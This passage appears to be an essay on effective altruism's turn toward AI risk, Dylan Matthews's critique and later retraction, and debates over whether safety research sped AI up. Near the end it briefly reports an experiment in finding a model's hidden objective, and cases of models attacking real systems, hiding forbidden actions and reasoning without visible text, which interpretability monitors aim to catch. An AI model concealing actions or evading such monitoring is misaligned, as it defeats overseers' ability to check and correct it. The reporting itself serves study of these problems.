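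In 2015 far more of the movement's money went to fighting poverty than to AI risk. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the comments, Carl Shulman, an influential early effective altruist, noted that Open Philanthropy had put $1 million into the AI grant programme that Musk was funding. It had also just given $25 million to GiveDirectly, and it ranked biosecurity above AI in its spreadsheet of possible priorities.

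In the 2015 survey, which reached 2,352 effective altruists, 37 percent named poverty as the top priority. By 2019, according to the research group Rethink Priorities, 42 percent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57 percent, or about a quarter of all respondents, had moved away from poverty, and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The more involved people were in the movement, the less they tended to favour poverty as a cause.

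The gap was clearer among the movement's leaders. A comment under *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, a later essay by Alexander, cites a 2019 poll in which leaders wanted 54 percent of resources to go to long-term causes and 24 percent to short-term ones. They wanted 31 percent to go to AI alone. In a 2023 survey of 30 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 23 said existential risk from AI should be a top priority. Thirteen called it the biggest issue facing humanity, while seven chose global health and wellbeing and six chose animal welfare.

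Ordinary members' priorities changed less. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, about 3,000 people rated global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity well above other causes, so poverty was still near the top but no longer had a clear lead. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, ratings for AI and animal welfare have climbed steadily since the survey first asked about them, and they were the only two causes to gain after 2022, so Alexander would have lost his bet. Climate change and mental health fell to their lowest average ratings on record. Even so, Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that, for each cause listed, at least half of respondents still wanted it to receive significant resources.

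Matthews was therefore right that the movement was turning toward AI, though his account fits the leaders better than the members. He was wrong to expect farm animals to lose out, at least in members' opinions, since animal welfare reached the top group of causes for the first time in 2024. But these surveys reach people who still consider themselves effective altruists, so they miss anyone who left in disgust over AI. In 2025, one person who had joined when the movement's online group had only a few hundred members complained that AI had taken most of the movement's attention.

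### Karnofsky changes his mind

One funder's change of mind could matter more than thousands of survey answers. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had been a well-informed sceptic. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to argue with people who disagreed. He thought one of those reasons was probably the distinction between tools and agents, which Matthews had also raised.

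He then got to know researchers in AI and machine learning, saw how they received Bostrom's book, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He did not find the strong reasons he had expected. By asking people outside the group, he did roughly what someone worried about its like-mindedness ought to do. In the same year, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area.

Karnofsky had also come to see effective altruism's ideas and people as more promising. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, lists a further change, in how much importance to attach to metrics and "feedback loops". Kaufman's case against AI work had rested on feedback, so the movement's biggest funder was rethinking the standard that had favoured poverty charities. This change had less to do with discoveries about AI than with how to judge a charity.

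### Whether there was a turn at all

Matthews wrote that effective altruism was at first "mostly about fighting global poverty". Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that this was never true of the people in charge. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online writing without taking part, and based the paper on 4,836 documents. The paper is about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or at least a great deal, in choosing what to do now. Journalists in 2022 treated longtermism as a new direction for effective altruists. Gleiberman says it had been there from the start, "hidden in plain sight", while the movement talked to the public about poverty and to its core members about AI and extinction.

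Her evidence about the founders is strong. Toby Ord, who started Giving What We Can, had been collaborating with Bostrom since 2004, and Bostrom helped design the group's first logo. Nick Beckstead set up its first American chapter in 2010 and told the press about ending poverty while writing a thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future. In 2012 William MacAskill, another founder, noted with approval that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were often persuaded later by the arguments about existential risk. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising group prioritised the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Vollmer's remark supports what the commenter under Carey's post had alleged three years earlier.

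Alexander, a defender of the movement, had agreed with much of this history in 2015. He told the reader who raised homeopathy that existential risk had been part of effective altruism since the beginning. So he and a severe critic of the movement both reject the idea that AI was a late addition, but they disagree about whether the founders were open about it.

GiveWell's history is hard to reconcile with Gleiberman's argument that everyone at the top of the movement had shared a plan from the start. She counts GiveWell as one of the movement's two founding organisations, but Karnofsky, who co-founded it, doubted the case for AI work for years before he publicly changed his mind. She also defines the movement by its founders, leaders, funders and most engaged members, and calls people who joined to fight poverty "grassroots effective altruists". Under that definition, no survey showing that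 most members cared about poverty could count against her argument.

Her paper also records a real change around 2016 and 2017, when leaders began to endorse the emphasis on AI more openly and some members protested that the central organisations were dictating priorities. Many of the objectors seem to have drifted away after 2018. She doesn't accuse anyone of being insincere about wanting to do good, but a donor who had given to Giving What We Can because of the bednets might still feel misled.

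### The article's influence

The Vox article spread quickly, and Carey said it was gaining thousands of shares on social media. The Chronicle of Philanthropy summarised it the day after it appeared, and the website NextBillion reprinted its opening within another day. Boing Boing introduced its extract with a jab at computer scientists who believe computer science has all the answers. Philanthropy Daily was more careful, adding that effective altruists as a whole care "an enormous amount" about global poverty.

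Later citations are much rarer. Matt Ball quoted the article with approval in 2021, in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, after rediscovering it while reading Open Philanthropy's website. Gleiberman's list of secondary sources includes two other articles by Matthews, from 2013 and 2022, but not this one.

Many writers have made similar charges, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they borrowed from Matthews, since anyone who attended the movement's events or read its forums could have reached the same conclusions. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan published "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" in the London Review of Books six weeks after the Vox article. Gleiberman credits her as one of the few early writers to notice the movement's links with the tech sector and with transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings through technology. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker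 worried publicly that effective altruism might lurch towards helping people who don't exist.

There is also evidence that the article changed few outsiders' minds. When MacAskill published a book on longtermism seven years later, journalists and academics were surprised that effective altruists were so interested in AI. They would have expected this if the Vox article had shaped the movement's public image. Matthews himself may have done more than any other writer to perpetuate the story that the movement had drifted, since Gleiberman includes his 2022 Vox article among those that described it as moving from bednets to AI with the help of billionaires' money.

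The article most clearly affected journalists, who, by Matthews's account, could no longer freely quote people at EA Global because of it. By 2020 the movement also had a written guide for members on responding to journalists, and the Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before giving interviews. Gleiberman chose not to interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another online.

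## Matthews's change of mind in 2026 and the dispute that followed

Four years after the conference, Matthews was still giving his money to global poverty charities. In a December 2019 newsletter essay, he described himself as "mostly 'short-termist'". The essay discussed a paper in which the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that in judging an action we can often ignore all its effects in the next hundred or even thousand years, because nearly everyone who will ever live will live after that.

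Matthews found the argument so tidy that he suspected it was missing something. His new objection was that he felt much more confident that we know how to prevent malaria deaths "than keep humanity going another 1,000 years". This is close to Kaufman's complaint about feedback and doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. He admitted that the paper made a strong case for giving the far future more of his time and money. He mentioned nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as things a longtermist might work on, but did not mention AI.

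In 2022 he wrote in Vox that effective altruism had changed his life "overwhelmingly for the better" and had inspired him to co-found Future Perfect, the section that published the piece. But he was anxious about the movement's turn towards longtermism and politics, and especially about how much depended on the fortunes of a few very large donors. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out one of the biggest of those fortunes, Sam Bankman-Fried's.

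### What he took back

On 15 April 2026 Matthews posted *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He said his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society and that helping people adapt to it was among the most important things anyone could do with a career.

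He illustrated this with three people he had met at the conference. Chris Olah, who was then doing AI work at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy PhD student, became responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Askell and Shlegeris didn't yet work on AI safety full time in 2015. Matthews had thought such careers a pretty bad bet, but he now says the bet "paid off more than I could have possibly imagined".

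The three careers show that AI became important and that people who took it seriously early gained influence over it, but not that this influence made a catastrophe less likely. They also aren't a fair sample, since Matthews says he has forgotten some of the people he met, and the ones who became prominent are easier to remember.

He blames two habits of thought. The first was waiting for mainstream institutions to react. He expected joint statements from computer scientists, and was waiting for banks and insurers to prepare for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives did sign such a statement, about the risk of extinction, in May 2023, eight years after his article.

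His other habit was to distrust anything that resembled futurism. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" who could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart people. This habit was more reasonable than he allows. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and finding that they were generally wrong, and for bad reasons. Matthews himself cites the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, as an example of such speculation going badly. In 2015, someone who knew only how futurists usually do had good reason to start out sceptical, but not to neglect the arguments about AI itself, and Matthews had given those only a paragraph.

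Matthews cites recent forecasts as evidence that the AI crowd can predict things. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of the milieu around effective altruism and AI risk, made predictions about AI developments in 2025. He calls their predictions very accurate, except that AI companies earned much more than the two had predicted. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Many people thought that figure was wild, but by April 2026 the industry was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

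These were forecasts about progress and money. Being right about how much companies will spend on data centres doesn't make someone right about whether AI will kill everyone, and Matthews mostly keeps those questions separate. He says his error was not a failure to adopt any particular view of how dangerous AI is or where it ranks among causes, since the people he met disagreed about that and still do. He remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, though he would no longer dismiss them outright.

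Matthews is less careful when he says he now trusts this community "much, much more", though he calls that a blunt heuristic. A good record of predicting how fast AI would advance is some reason to listen to the same people about its dangers, because both judgements depend on understanding the technology. But it is a weaker reason than it looks, since nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe.

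In the new essay, Matthews drops the assumption that AI was idle speculation, which had made the "rounding error" remark sound so absurd in 2015. He doesn't withdraw his complaints about meta-charity and the movement's makeup, or say that money for bednets should have gone to AI. He also never mentions the argument from tiny probabilities, and someone could accept everything in the essay and still reject that argument.

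He also joined Coefficient Giving in December 2025 to work on grants for economic growth and abundance, according to his staff page, *Dylan Matthews*. The organisation is a major funder of AI safety, so he has some reason to think well of the field, although AI safety isn't his job. He mentions the connection in the essay.

### Whether safety work changed anything

One commenter on the forum accepted that Matthews had been wrong about AI but didn't think this vindicated the movement's turn towards it. The commenter had once found a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic" and now thought the safety community had been right about progress, or even too cautious. But the commenter couldn't find strong evidence that the community's work had reduced the danger.

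The commenter's challenge is about counterfactual impact. AI companies want products that behave reliably, and their customers dislike black boxes, so the companies might have paid for interpretability research anyway. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had long since made hostile machines a familiar idea. Once chatbots became impressive, the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without help from effective altruists. The commenter thought the movement might have done more good by sticking to bednets and hen welfare, partly because AI safety had alienated people.

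Someone replied that bednets look much worse if AI kills everyone in a few years. Another person pointed out that a net lasts only about three years, so it could still save a child before then. But the standard estimates of a net's value assume that the child goes on to live a full life, with forty years of higher income. The first reply is therefore right, but a 10 percent chance that everyone dies soon lowers the expected value of bednets by at most about a tenth. Bednets become nearly worthless only to someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die soon.

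A more direct answer listed what effective altruists had built. Governments have more and better-staffed AI safety institutes, outside evaluators such as METR test what new models can do, and training programmes bring capable people into the field. Many of those people accepted lower pay or less glamorous jobs to do this work. Even if some of this would have happened eventually, effective altruists made it happen sooner.

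Another participant objected that these are all intermediate results, while the original complaint was about whether the work makes anyone safer. The person who wrote the list partly agreed, but said that AI hasn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody can have prevented one. That is a fair answer, but it leaves donors in much the same position Kaufman described in 2015, funding work whose final result they can't observe. They can now at least check whether evaluators find faults in real models and whether companies fix them.

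Interpretability is the easiest part of the field to check. The forum participants argued over an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The sceptic suspected that the successful teams had only searched the training data. One of them had, because the rules barred it from using the main interpretability tool. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the tool works, but weaker evidence that it is needed.

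By the end of 2026 Anthropic was using such tools on its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, which had proved difficult. It now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic had begun to build monitors based on this method, but the team didn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

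The need for them is growing. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. The team also investigates why models misbehave, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar retreat at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.

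The sceptic was therefore too pessimistic in treating interpretability as a field with little to show, but Olah's original ambition is still out of reach. It is harder to judge how much of this research would have happened anyway. Both teams work at companies with commercial reasons to understand their products, but Olah was doing this research years before there was a chatbot industry to pay for it, which suggests that people who worried early did bring it forward.

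Another commenter on the forum estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth is worth about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has disbursed in its history. Matthews had feared that AI would divert money from the poor, but money made from AI may end up going to them. If a tenth of the pledged amount went to fighting poverty, it would be about 135 times what donors gave to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014.

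But the pledge's value depends on what Anthropic's shares are worth, and people who expect such gifts have a reason to go easy on the company. Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

### Whether worried people sped AI up

Matthews had also suggested in 2015 that AI safety research might bring on the disaster it was meant to prevent. Carey had replied in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that the field put safety ahead of capability, and cited a talk in which Russell recommended more work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. He added that forecasting, and rallying politicians and researchers who understood the risk, seemed "even more unambiguously good". It would be odd if all of these approaches made things worse.

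In 2026, henryaj's post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* answered Matthews's retraction by arguing that people who feared AI had helped to build it. Its examples are training from human feedback, the discovery of scaling laws, and the founding of Anthropic. Two of the three people Matthews had held up as successes, Olah and Askell, went to Anthropic, so careers he counted as achievements are part of the damage in henryaj's account.

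In training from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worried about AI risk, developed the method at OpenAI with colleagues including Dario Amodei, then his manager. henryaj calls the method essential to turning language models into useful assistants.

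In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had wanted to train AI systems on human judgements of their actions. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical because such judgements are expensive. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, as systems learned to mislead the people judging them, but he thought nobody would work seriously on those failures until someone had built it. A first attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising, and OpenAI completed its first such project in 2019.

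In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two guesses agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He also argued that any delay gained by withholding the method would be partly lost later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly, leaving less time to study systems close to the dangerous kind.

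In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that human feedback was not yet very important commercially. A commenter disagreed, crediting human feedback with most of the success of ChatGPT, which had just become the fastest-growing consumer application in history. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT's effect on AI was like an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on well-written example conversations would have worked about as well. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without human feedback and which the commenter considered commercially unviable. This evidence is useful, but it relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the system.

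The two were closer than they sounded. The commenter put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent, and thought this extra money might hasten powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Multiplying the high ends of these estimates, four weeks by five, gives only about five months, though the commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

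Another commenter posed a dilemma. If someone else would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did no good, and if nobody would have, it did harm by speeding up AI. The reply was that most science has its effect by making something happen sooner or differently, and that the harm then has to be weighed against the good. That answers the dilemma, but it also means that defenders can't dismiss the harm by saying the method would have arrived on schedule without Christiano, and then credit him with years of earlier safety research.

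Scaling laws describe how a language model's performance improves, quite predictably, as developers add computing power and data. Without them, henryaj argues, nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. The post quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for OpenAI's next model, while many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. This suggests that he made a real difference to the timing. But some of those colleagues only wanted to scale up more gradually, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported similar regularities in 2017, and Google researchers with no special interest in safety had invented the transformer.

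Anthropic's part is harder to estimate. Its founding added a leading competitor, but it also employs many of the people whose safety research Matthews admires. According to henryaj, Anthropic gave some users private access to an early Claude before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI started the race to release chatbots to the public. The post concedes that all of this might have happened anyway.

Persuasion, which Carey had thought the safest kind of work, perhaps had the largest effect. Another participant in the forum debate suggested that early talk about AI risk had made the race start sooner by getting key leaders obsessed with the technology and helping to launch OpenAI. Musk, who spoke on the conference's AI panel, co-founded OpenAI four months later, citing the danger of AI as one of his reasons. Google already owned DeepMind by then, so a race of some kind was likely without him. Nobody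 in these exchanges tried to estimate how many months sooner the race started because of his decision.
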